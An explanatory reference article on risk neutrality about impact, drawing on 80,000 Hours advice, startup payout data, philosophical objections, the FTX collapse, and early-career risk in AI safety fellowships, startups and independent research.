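# Risk neutrality about impact and early-career risk-taking in altruistic and AI safety careers

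## What it means to be risk-neutral about impact

Risk neutrality about impact means ranking options by the expected amount of good they do, however widely the outcomes vary. In career advice, the idea supports recommending that people who want to help others take more career risk than people who work mainly for their own benefit. The best-known source of that recommendation is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. The advice is directly relevant to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because many people in that field work at young organizations or live on short grants. However, 80,000 Hours does not recommend complete risk neutrality.

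### Expected value

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* gives the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 200 lives and a 90% chance of saving 10. The long shot saves 20 lives in expectation (0.10 × 200) and the safer option saves 9 (0.90 × 10). A person who is risk-neutral about impact takes the long shot, despite knowing it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. A risk-averse person prefers a surer outcome to a gamble with an equal or somewhat higher expected value, and may well choose the safer option here.

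80,000 Hours' *Expected value* defends ranking options this way on the grounds that someone who does so repeatedly should end up with the most value over time. A career gives one person few chances to repeat a bet, but a thousand people can each make it once. If they all take the long shot and their results are independent, about 100 succeed and together save roughly 20,000 lives, against roughly 9,000 if they all play safe. The long shots would come out behind only if fewer than 45 people succeeded, and the chance of that is negligible. So the group runs almost no risk, although each member runs a large one. This holds only if the risks are uncorrelated, meaning that the bets don't tend to fail for many people at the same time.

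### Income, resources and the good done

People can be risk-averse about their own income, the resources available to a cause, or the good that results. The case for risky careers depends on distinguishing these three.

Caution about one's own income makes sense for almost everyone because money has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar adds less value for the person who spends it. 80,000 Hours observes that most people would take a certain $10 million over a 20% chance of $100 million, although the gamble pays $20 million on average. Their choice is reasonable because the first $10 million buys nearly everything they want.

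Each extra dollar also does less for a cause than the one before, but the decline is slower. In *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, Brian Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million to a donor with Tomasik's goals, since nobody can easily find a thousand equally good places to give. If the limit is 400 times, a 1-in-400 chance of $1 billion is worth no more than a sure $1 million, even though it pays $2.5 million on average. Tomasik adds that small new charities with few funders have particular reason to be cautious, because their first funding determines whether they get started.

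80,000 Hours similarly considers it reasonable to give up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that anyone should give up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The second comparison is less telling than it looks, because the gamble's expected payout is also $2 billion, so even slightly diminishing returns would make it the worse choice. A fairer test of scale would offer a 20% chance of $20 billion.

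Diminishing returns to money cannot explain risk aversion about the good done, which is measured in lives saved or whatever else the person ultimately values. The EA Forum's *Risk aversion* entry calls this the "pure" kind and notes that it appears irrational under a variety of assumptions, though some philosophers defend it. In ordinary cases, 80,000 Hours would take a 50% chance of saving 100 lives over a certainty of saving 10. It also reports that the people it advises often want to feel confident of having done "some" good. That wish is understandable, but it concerns the helper's satisfaction more than the people who need help.

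### Sam's choice

Carl Shulman, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, applied the distinction to careers in *Salary or startup?*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2012. His example is Sam, a software engineer who earns $120,000 a year at Google and is tempted to put his savings into his own company. He would work harder, and the company might well fail and earn him nothing.

To gauge the size of the gamble, Shulman used *The Incentives to Start New Companies*, by the economists Hall and Woodward (2007). They used data from 1987 through 2005 on American startups that had raised venture capital, which is money that specialist funds invest in young companies in exchange for part-ownership. They calculated what the founders' shares were worth when each company went public, was sold or closed, and estimated a value for the remaining companies.

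| Founders' combined payout, in 2006 dollars | Share of companies | Share of all payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |

Founding teams received $9.2 million on average, but two-thirds of them got less than $1 million. About 2% of the companies paid their founders more than $100 million, and those companies yielded about 51% of the value.

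Hall and Woodward measured what such a gamble is worth to someone who will spend the money by using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the person would find as good as the gamble. It depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At a coefficient of 0, an extra dollar is worth the same at any level of wealth. At 1, doubling someone's wealth halves the value of the next dollar. At 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3, to an eighth.

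A simplified gamble shows the effect. Suppose a founder has $3 million, including future earning power (Hall and Woodward's assumption), and a 10% chance of gaining $90 million, with a 90% chance of gaining nothing. The mean gain is $9 million. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the value of wealth follows its logarithm, so the certainty equivalent C, in millions, solves ln(3 + C) = 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 93. C is about $1.2 million, and it falls to about $0.3 million with a coefficient of 2. The possible $90 million adds little because each extra dollar matters less to the founder as wealth grows.

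On the real distribution, Hall and Woodward found that the certainty equivalent falls from $9.2 million at a coefficient of 0 to $2.0 million at 1, $0.9 million at 2 and $0.6 million at 3. Economists disagree about which coefficient describes people best. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Even a coefficient of 1 reduces the value of a startup stake by more than three-quarters.

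The median company took 49 months from its first venture funding to its exit, and Hall and Woodward assumed that a typical team had three founders. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each founder's stake is then worth a little over $6,000 a month, on top of whatever modest salary the startup pays. Google pays Sam $10,000 a month, so if he wants money only to spend, the two jobs are roughly comparable, and Google may well be better. Without the adjustment for risk, the same stake is worth about $63,000 a month, so the startup looks far better if he means to give most of a fortune away.

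Shulman argues that Sam's additional donations do not lose value as his additional purchases do. A tenth pair of shoes does Sam little good, but a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, so he can often treat giving $1,000 as equal to a 1-in-10 chance of giving $10,000. Shulman suggests that Sam might pledge, for example, half of any proceeds above $10 million. In the data, the whole team's payout exceeded $10 million at only 13% of companies, so the pledge would rarely cost Sam anything, and he would already be rich if it did.

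The weak point is that every company in the data had already raised venture capital. A rough break-even calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how much the chance of getting that far matters. Sam's salary over 49 months is $490,000. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) later put the average payoff at $5.8 million per founder. If a startup that never reaches venture funding pays nothing, a risk-neutral donor needs about an 8.4% chance of reaching it ($490,000 ÷ $5.8 million) to match the salary. Assuming that Sam loses all 49 months of salary is harsh, since he could return to a salaried job once investors had turned him down. If he gave up after 18 months, the threshold would be about 3.4%.

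Nobody knows Sam's chance of success. Tomasik's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* cites Ryan Carey's estimate that 0.2% to 4% of those who seek venture funding get it. Tomasik thinks this is too low for people who could get a job at Google and uses 30%, an admitted guess. Carey's whole range is below 8.4% and Tomasik's figure is well above it, so the conclusion depends on the number with the least evidence behind it. With Tomasik's default settings, which also allow for diminishing returns to donations, founding a company comes out only slightly ahead of earning a salary.

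The data are also old, and the average covers years that differed widely. Founders' payouts averaged around $10 million per company for most of the 1990s, jumped to about $50 million in 1999 and 2000, then fell to around $3 million until 2003.

### The argument in five premises

Sam does good by giving money away. The same reasoning can apply to people who do good through the work itself, as researchers, campaigners or founders of nonprofits. In general form it has five premises:

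1. Helping twice as many people is twice as good.
2. One person's contribution is small beside the whole field, so its returns barely diminish.
3. Results are skewed, so rare successes supply most of the expected good.
4. Other people avoid risk, so risky paths are short of people.
5. A person can limit the downside (what happens if a path goes badly, for that person or for the world), especially early in a career.

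Constant returns alone make a person indifferent between a long shot and a sure thing with the same expected value. The argument that long shots are often worth more also depends on the skew in results, the shortage of competitors, and a limited downside.

80,000 Hours guesses that, for a cause as a whole, the value of money grows with its logarithm. If a field already has $1 billion, an extra $10 million then does 9.96 times as much good as an extra $1 million, while an extra $1 billion does only about 690 times as much good as $1 million. A person whose contribution is a small part of the field's resources can therefore be nearly risk-neutral about resources, but 80,000 Hours adds the condition that the person's results must not rise and fall with everyone else's.

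The evidence for skewed results is strong where researchers can measure outcomes in money, as Hall and Woodward did with founders' payouts. 80,000 Hours holds that research and entrepreneurship in general follow the same pattern, with the most successful people responsible for a significant fraction of the total impact. That is plausible, but impact is much harder to measure than payouts.

The evidence that others avoid risk is thinner, and 80,000 Hours calls this its "impression." It argues from incentives, since an official who funds five promising projects that all fail will probably lose their job, even if each was a good bet, and will get little reward if one succeeds. It also cites a study in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took more risks in funding medical research than the US National Institutes of Health and seemed to get better results. An interviewee in 80,000 Hours'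 *Anonymous answers* finds a 1-in-20 chance of a huge impact unappealing, and so expects others to neglect such chances too.

However, some evidence suggests that people enter risky careers because they overrate their chances. More than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but only 2% did. Hall and Woodward suggest that people may keep founding companies on such poor terms either because they mind risk less than others do or because they are too optimistic about their own prospects. If optimism already draws enough people into a risky path, a newcomer gains no advantage from being willing to take the risk.

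80,000 Hours illustrates how the downside can be limited with the example of Bill Gates, who left Harvard to start Microsoft but kept the option of returning. Trying an ambitious path also gives people information that improves their later choices. Someone who finds out quickly that a path will not work can often switch without losing much, which is one reason the advice favors taking risks early.

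### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours advises people to deal with the downside before aiming high. It suggests listing possible long-term paths and asking what would happen in the worst 10% of cases. It advises changing or dropping any path that might do serious harm to the world, ruin the person's health or reputation, or leave them unable to support a dependent. It makes no exception for a harmful path that looks good on balance. For those who go on, it recommends having a backup plan and, over time, building up good health and career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve later options.

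For each path that remains, 80,000 Hours then suggests imagining the top 5% or 10% of outcomes and seriously considering the path where that outcome is best. This rule of thumb can favor a different path than expected value would. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives has a better upside than a certainty of saving 30, but it saves only 20 in expectation. The rule works best where rare successes produce most of the good.

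In personal life, the advice is instead to seek "good enough" income, friendships and security, and to save ambition for impact. Even for impact, 80,000 Hours says that it does not endorse "100% risk neutrality," citing moral uncertainty among other reasons. It also remains somewhat cautious about large sums of money, a limit that drew more attention after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. It believes that people who want to do good more often aim too low than too high, but it advises the most overconfident among them to choose more realistic plans.

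## Objections to risk neutrality about impact

The most basic objection to risk neutrality is that someone can agree that saving 200 lives is 20 times as good as saving 10 and still refuse to rank gambles by their averages. It is the most basic because someone who makes it can accept premise 1 and reject only what 80,000 Hours infers from it. Objections to the other premises depend more on facts, such as how much money a field can use and how well people judge their own chances.

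### Risk aversion about the good itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes less. In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight, which depends on the chance of getting at least that much. A risk-neutral person uses the probability as the weight, while a cautious person uses something lower, such as the square of the probability.

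Suppose a project has equal chances of saving 10 or 30 lives, for an expected value of 20. The cautious person counts the 10 guaranteed lives in full and gives the 20 extra lives a weight of a quarter (0.5 squared). The total is 15, so they would rather save 16 for certain. Squaring the probabilities also reverses the earlier choice between a 10% chance of saving 200 lives and a 90% chance of saving 10. The long shot is now worth 2 (0.01 × 200) and the safer option 8.1 (0.81 × 10). Diminishing returns don't explain these preferences, because every life still counts equally.

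Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. That is a moral claim, and someone on Buchak's side could answer that other people's lives call for more caution. But Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds that risk-averse theories like Buchak's, combined with the view that the far future matters most, sometimes favor hastening human extinction. Pettigrew takes no position on which assumption to give up.

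Career choice depends more on what the person is cautious about. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates aversion to the worst states of the world from aversion to one's own actions doing no good. Aversion to the worst states gives little reason to choose a safe career. One person's work adds a small amount to the world's total value, which is already very uncertain. Unless that work tends to fail just when everything else goes badly, its riskiness hardly changes the odds of a terrible outcome. Aversion to the worst states may even favor work on preventing catastrophes, however unlikely any one person is to make the difference.

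The people who tell 80,000 Hours that they want to be confident of having done "some" good seem to have the second kind of aversion. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this aversion conflicts with wanting the best for others. One of their examples involves a coin toss and a small bonus of unspecified size. The figures below show how good the world will be, with the bonus set at 1.

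| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

A fair coin determines whether the world would be worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) without a person's help. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so a person who wants to be sure of making a difference may prefer A. But A leaves the world at 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while B leaves it at 10 on heads and 21 on tails. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B, because it has the same chance of 10 and offers 21 instead of 20 otherwise.

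The conflict grows when several people choose. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each take a safe option that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky options are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both play safe, they save four lives and do some harm. If both take the risk, they save four lives and do no harm, although one of them will have achieved nothing. If each insists on being sure of saving someone personally, both will play safe and reach the worse result, and both can see this in advance.

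Greaves and colleagues don't call such preferences immoral. They suggest that people may really want their own lives to be meaningful, which is a different aim from benevolence. *Better difference-making views* sets out modified versions of the preference that avoid these problems, for instance by no longer treating inaction as the special point of comparison. The argument therefore shows that the common wish to be certain of having made a difference can leave other people worse off, but it doesn't rule out every form of caution about one's own impact.

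### Bankman-Fried and the size of the bet

Premise 2 holds that one person's contribution is too small for its returns to diminish much. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, is the best-known example of someone who ignored this limit on size. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in April 2022, he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running short of good uses for it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that altruists should be roughly risk-neutral about money, and said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing was "not so crazy" for a donor.

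Wiblin's text for the episode described it as "totally rational" to prefer a 10% chance of donating $15 billion to a certain $1 billion, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. After FTX collapsed that November, Wiblin (2022) called this "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error" in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. A foundation with $15 billion would more than double, and perhaps quintuple, the resources of the neglected fields that Bankman-Fried favored, and its later grants would go to weaker projects. Wiblin leaned towards the certain $1 billion, but would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million.

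A simple model, which is this reference's own and not Wiblin's, shows why the size of the bet matters. Suppose that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its total resources, and that the field already has F billion dollars. The gamble is then worth taking if

0.1 × ln((F + 15) ÷ F) > ln((F + 1) ÷ F).

The two sides are equal when F is about 11.5. The table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent for fields of different sizes.

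| What the field already has | Certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.32 billion |
| $5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| $11.5 billion | $1.00 billion |
| $20 billion | $1.15 billion |
| $50 billion | $1.33 billion |

For the gamble in millions, the threshold is also a thousand times lower, at about $11.5 million. Any sizeable field has much more money than that. In a field with $1 billion, a 10% chance of $15 million is worth about $1.49 million, almost as much as its average of $1.5 million.

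Wiblin left logarithmic calculations out of the post, partly for fear that readers would trust a simplified model too much. The real case is close. If $15 billion would multiply a field's resources by between two and five, the field already has between $3.75 billion and $15 billion, and the point where the better choice switches between the gamble and the sure sum falls inside that range. One reader replied that the gamble was probably still right, since the sure sum is better only if the last dollars do roughly a third as much good as the first. Wiblin had guessed that they do less than half as much. If the value of a dollar falls steadily, a drop to exactly half would still favor the gamble. Wiblin accepted that there was a plausible case for either choice.

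The coin flip for $20 billion is easier to judge. Its average payout equals the $10 billion at stake, so any diminishing returns make it a bad bet, as with 80,000 Hours' $2 billion example. In the fairer version of that example, with a prize of $20 billion, the gamble is the better choice under the logarithmic model in any field that already has more than about $5.7 billion.

Existing funds also carry obligations that a new windfall does not. Once people have built organizations and careers around a foundation's money, losing all of it leaves their work unfinished. Wiblin considered this at least as important as the exact shape of the returns. However, most people choosing a career will never control such sums, and premise 2 still holds for them if their risks are largely their own.

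### Risks that many people share

A donor who supplies a thousandth of a field's money can still be wrong to ignore risk if the other donors lose money at the same time. Tomasik, drawing on an argument by Paul Christiano, gives the example of a charity whose first $100 million prevents one unit of suffering per dollar, and whose further funding prevents 0.9 units per dollar. In a good year the charity has $110 million, so another dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a market crash cuts its budget to $90 million, another dollar prevents one unit. An investment that pays off only in good years therefore provides money when each extra dollar prevents less suffering.

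Donations follow markets. In 2008 and 2009, gifts to Yale fell by 28% while the stock market fell by 38%, and gifts from individuals to MIT fell by 32%. But Tomasik doubts that the effect is large, because the value of an extra dollar falls much more slowly for a charity than for a person as they get more money. He concludes that altruists should remain far closer to risk neutrality than most investors.

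The objection has less force against risks specific to one startup, such as a product that nobody wants or a cofounder who leaves. These risks do not affect other donors' fortunes, so a founder who plans to donate the proceeds can accept them where an ordinary founder would hesitate. But startups also tend to suffer in a general downturn, and that part of the risk is shared with other donors. Tomasik adds that two altruists should usually join separate startups. If each startup has a 3% chance of paying an altruist $10 million, the chance of at least one success is 5.9% if the two join startups with independent outcomes, compared with 3% if they join the same one.

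FTX shows how one company's risk can become a shared risk. When the interview appeared, Bankman-Fried was the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist projects, so the firm's failure hurt many organizations at once. People who work directly on a problem can also share risks. If a hundred researchers rely on one funder, or their projects all depend on one unproven idea, they are not making independent bets, so they cannot count on some projects' successes to offset others' failures.

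### Overestimated upsides

Even if rare successes do most of the good (premise 3), a person still has to recognize which path offers one. Estimates of distant successes rest on very little evidence, and the path with the highest estimate tends to be the one most overestimated. Suppose ten paths would each do 100 units of good, and a person's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177. The chosen path will usually look worse on closer study, an effect called regression to the mean. 80,000 Hours lists this among the main arguments against aiming high. Its own rule of thumb, to compare paths by their best 5% or 10% of outcomes, is especially vulnerable to this problem.

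A long shot can still have the higher expected value after the correction if its estimated advantage was large enough. The 10% chance of saving 200 lives still beats the 90% chance of saving 10 if its true probability is only 5% (10 expected lives against 9), but not if it is 4% (8 against 9). A person who prefers a long shot should therefore ask how large an error in the estimate would change the choice. For many careers, estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

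People's judgment of their own chances adds to the problem, though one popular example overstates it. The 2% success rate in 80,000 Hours' basketball example fits the NBA, the main American league, but not professional basketball as a whole. According to the NCAA's *Estimated probability of competing in professional athletics* (updated March 2026), NBA teams drafted 3.4% of eligible men from the top college division in 2024, but about 52% played professionally somewhere in their first year after college, many of them abroad.

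Players remain about as hopeful as 80,000 Hours reported. Barr-Redmond (2026), in *Student-athletes report strong confidence in career readiness, future opportunities*, reports that 78% of men in the division thought it at least somewhat likely that they would become professional or Olympic athletes. Compared with 52%, this suggests moderate optimism, since players who answered "somewhat likely" were not predicting certain success. The survey did not cover their chances of reaching the NBA in particular, about which they may have been badly wrong.

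Bankman-Fried's forecast is a more relevant warning for altruists. In the interview, he estimated a less than 10% chance that he would ultimately give away under $1 billion, and about a 50% chance that he would give more than $50 billion. FTX failed seven months later. A single bad outcome cannot prove a 10% estimate wrong, but Bankman-Fried was the person best placed to know the company's condition.

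### Whether other people avoid risk

According to Premise 4, risky paths are short of people because others avoid them. The research most often cited for this is about institutions. *Incentives and Creativity*, by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for several years, gives them freedom to change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health have usually had shorter review cycles and goals set in advance.

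The economists followed scientists before and after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them, and compared them with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. They gave extra weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees, to make the groups more alike. After appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the NIH scientists. They also published more papers that attracted little notice, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

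This is good evidence that a funder can gain by tolerating failure, although Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random and may have spotted promise that the comparison did not account for. It is only indirect evidence about career choice, because the scientists already had strong records and the institute protected them while they experimented. Someone who quits a job and lives on savings while trying an unproven idea lacks that protection.

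If most funders avoid long shots, that person will have fewer competitors working on them but will also find it harder to get money to continue. Institutional caution therefore mainly helps people who have a patient funder or can do without one. The study also doesn't show that individuals avoid risky careers.

### When failure does harm

All these calculations assume that failure achieves nothing, but many projects can do harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a social program that aims to reduce crime but increases it. Such harm can easily overturn the case for a long shot. In the earlier example, the 10% chance of saving 200 lives would become the worse option if each failure caused more than about 12 deaths (20 − 0.9 × 12.2 ≈ 9).

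Soon after FTX collapsed, the forum post *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* (2022) criticized 80,000 Hours for giving advice about backup plans that covered the consequences for the person taking the risk but neglected customers, employees and the charities that might come to depend on promised donations. The passage it quoted from *Be more ambitious* told readers to look for serious risks, then immediately discussed personal ones. The article's current version tells readers to first consider how a path might make the world much worse.

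The same post argues that effective altruist ideas were part of the reason for Bankman-Fried's extreme risk-taking, but grants that personality probably explains much of it. His public statements support a link between those ideas and his risk-taking. He told students at Stanford that anyone who planned to earn money for charity and had a better than 30% chance of reaching their target was almost certainly not ambitious enough.

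The collapse of FTX involved fraud, not just a failed bet. The company lent its customers' money to Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. If Alameda had lost only its owners' money, the episode would have been a test of how much risk a rich donor should take. But the customers had not agreed to the gamble, and using their deposits would have been wrong even if Alameda had recovered and paid everyone back.

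## Early-career risk in AI safety: startups, independent research and unusual paths

Under premise 5, a person can limit the downside of a risky path, especially early in a career. Someone who tries one at 23 can follow it for decades if it goes well and has time to recover if it fails. Young people also tend to have fewer commitments, such as children to support.

A made-up example shows how much the remaining time matters. Suppose a person's ordinary work does 1 unit of good a year. They spend a year trying a risky path and do no good in that time, but have a 10% chance of moving into work that does 5 units a year. If the path fails, they go back to ordinary work. Each later year is then worth 1.4 units on average (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1).

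| Working years left | Good done by ordinary work throughout | Average good done by trying the risky path first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 |

The trial is worthwhile because the person can stop if it fails. If less than three and a half years are left, the trial is no longer worth the lost year.

### Resets and their exceptions

How easily people can go back depends on the career. In anonymous interviews that 80,000 Hours published to show a range of opinions, one person describes an unusually easy way back in the United States, where graduates can spend two years on almost anything, including a startup that fails, and still get into a top law or business school. This person says these schools get so many applicants from prestigious firms that a failed nonprofit can help someone stand out. The interviewee did not know whether this holds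 in other countries.

Another interviewee recommends becoming financially independent early, perhaps through a lucrative job, and starting risky projects once failure no longer matters. The same person warns that people adapt less easily to new problems in their 40s and 50s. By then, they may have spent many of their best years earning money.

People who want influence in government may need to be cautious at first. One interviewee tells law students that joining a standard nonprofit straight after graduation is the worst thing they could do, because a mainstream job would give them the credibility and connections they need later. Students who leave academia, or merely tell their adviser that they might not seek an academic job, can also struggle to return to an academic career path.

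### Short AI timelines

If very capable AI will arrive soon, people give up more by waiting, but they also have less time to try again after a failure. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could do almost any job people do at a computer.

- In the fast scenario, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
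- In the medium scenario, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
- In the slow scenario, current methods stop improving and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, possibly for decades.

Some people argue for acting as if the fast scenario were certain, since the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would matter more. But a new student might not have graduated by 2029, and a three-year law degree would be a poor way to change careers for someone who hoped to influence how AGI arrives.

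Todd estimates that someone who has spent ten years rising in government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose the fast and medium scenarios are equally likely, and preparation would make a graduate 10 times as useful in the medium one. The graduate should then prepare, unless the same help is worth roughly 10 times as much in the fast scenario. Todd therefore advises younger people to lean towards the medium scenario. Established people have less to gain from preparing and can focus more on the fast one.

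Preparation should still bring benefits fairly soon. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from the same month, Todd suggests planning over five or ten years. He argues that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive is worthwhile even over five. But someone who achieves nothing during the training year would need another five years to make up the loss. To break even within five years in total, the training would have to raise their output by 25%. Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

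### Fellowships and what follows them

Many people try AI safety through a short fellowship. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In summer 2026, it offered fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel, so taking part cost them little. Getting in has become much harder.

| MATS program | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% |
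| Around 2024 | About 15% |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% of all applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| Summer 2026 | About 5.5% |

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, gave the 2022 and 2025 rates in a discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The figure of about 15% comes from an earlier forum comment by Kidd. An analysis by MATS (2026) reports roughly 2,200 applications and 120 offers, which gives the 2026 rate.

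A rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work. In the same analysis, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis covered only people who got in, so applications may be better at identifying clearly weak candidates than this suggests. About 26% of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*.

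Applicants rejected in AI safety have few similar places to try. Kidd points out that people rejected by Harvard or Google can go to comparable universities or companies, whereas AI safety has only about 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. The usual fallback is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. Both build skills, but they can be deeply unsatisfying for people who expect AGI soon.

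MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but that figure doesn't measure job stability. MATS also followed up with 36 scholars about five months after they finished a four-month extension in 2024, and 18 responded. Six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing PhDs and three (17%) had no paid position. The follow-up report's summary lists 6% at technical safety organizations, while its body lists about 17% at established organizations. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and succeeded.

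Because half the group did not reply, the true share without paid work could be anywhere from 8% (3 of 36) to 58% (21 of 36).

Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*. Of these fellows, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done another one afterwards. Some of them may have failed to find a job, while others may have needed six months of training instead of three. Clay also estimated by eye that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety. The data cover only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn.

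These figures don't show what would have happened without the fellowships, which select people who are already capable and motivated. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead, allowing several answers, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% named it with a mentor. Some would therefore have worked on AI safety anyway.

A better test would be to choose at random among similar applicants and follow both those accepted and those rejected. Kidd has discussed such a trial for MATS. Even this trial would mainly measure jobs and publications, because nobody can directly observe how much a researcher reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

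### Startups

An AI safety startup, which can be a company or a nonprofit, succeeds if it does valuable work that no existing organization would have done. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded one. These startups include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. The 10% figure doesn't measure how many of the startups achieve much.

Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. He estimates that the research talent at work grows by 25% a year, which would make it only about six times larger in that time. He argues that new organizations could train and employ many more people, though he acknowledges a conflict of interest as the founder of one.

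Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator now support new AI safety organizations, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator has funded several AI security companies. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. In May, Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a very good new organization could raise a lot of money quickly. He expected donations from Anthropic's founders, who have pledged most of their shares, to add tens of billions of dollars over time.

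Even so, joining an existing organization may do more good. Todd thinks entrepreneurial people underrate this option because building something new feels more satisfying than making another organization 5% more effective. Yet making a 100-person organization 5% more effective adds as much as five average employees would, without the risk that a new organization will fail.

Lack of experience is another reason to wait. One reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* advises people to work in the field before founding anything. Founders must make difficult judgments without a mentor and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. The commenter struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If that is right, the case for taking risks early is weaker for startups than for other paths, although a newcomer could found one with someone more experienced.

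Companies also have to find customers and investors. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes people willing to use the internet. The comparison is imperfect, since a business will pay to prevent its own losses but has less reason to pay to protect everyone else. Andon Labs, a safety startup, says it has a small pool of customers and recommends charging them more. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology company AE Studio, supports safety startups but accepts that they may pursue whatever appeals to investors instead of the most useful work.

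If a startup closes, a founder who can program will usually find another job, but any harm the startup has done may be harder to undo. Several people who were worried about AI safety founded companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that now build the most powerful AI. A small startup can also speed up AI development by selling these companies training environments, which are simulated tasks that AI models practice on. In the replies to *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter suspects that such startups make matters worse, while another thinks they help on balance because they can teach models to lie less and behave more predictably.

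Kidd knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The small number is only partly reassuring, because if each of the 150 does 1 unit of good, two harmful startups would cancel out all of it by doing 75 units of harm each. That is possible if results are as skewed as the founders' payouts in Hall and Woodward's data.

Attempts to recruit people can also backfire. Another commenter helped with AI safety recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was that the person left their job to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI.

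### Independent research

Independent research is easier to begin than a startup because it needs no cofounders or customers. It succeeds if it produces results that help the field or are good enough to earn a job or another grant. About three-quarters of the scholars in the 2024 MATS extension published something, counting blog posts and code. However, they had already passed two rounds of selection, and unlike people working alone, they had mentors and research managers. The managers' help was more valuable than in the main program because the mentors were less involved.

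In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a software developer who goes by rmoehn describes spending four years trying to become an alignment researcher while living in southern Japan. The researcher Paul Christiano funded nine months of this work in 2019 and early 2020. At other times, rmoehn was a research student or worked part-time. After two funds rejected applications for further grants, rmoehn gave up.

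rmoehn regretted trying to produce results before learning the basics of machine learning, and moving between topics instead of building experience in one. Living far from other researchers made it harder to form the relationships that might have led to funding, and the lack of funding then made it harder to meet people. In 2020, rmoehn was accepted to AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, but could not raise enough money to cover the months of the program.

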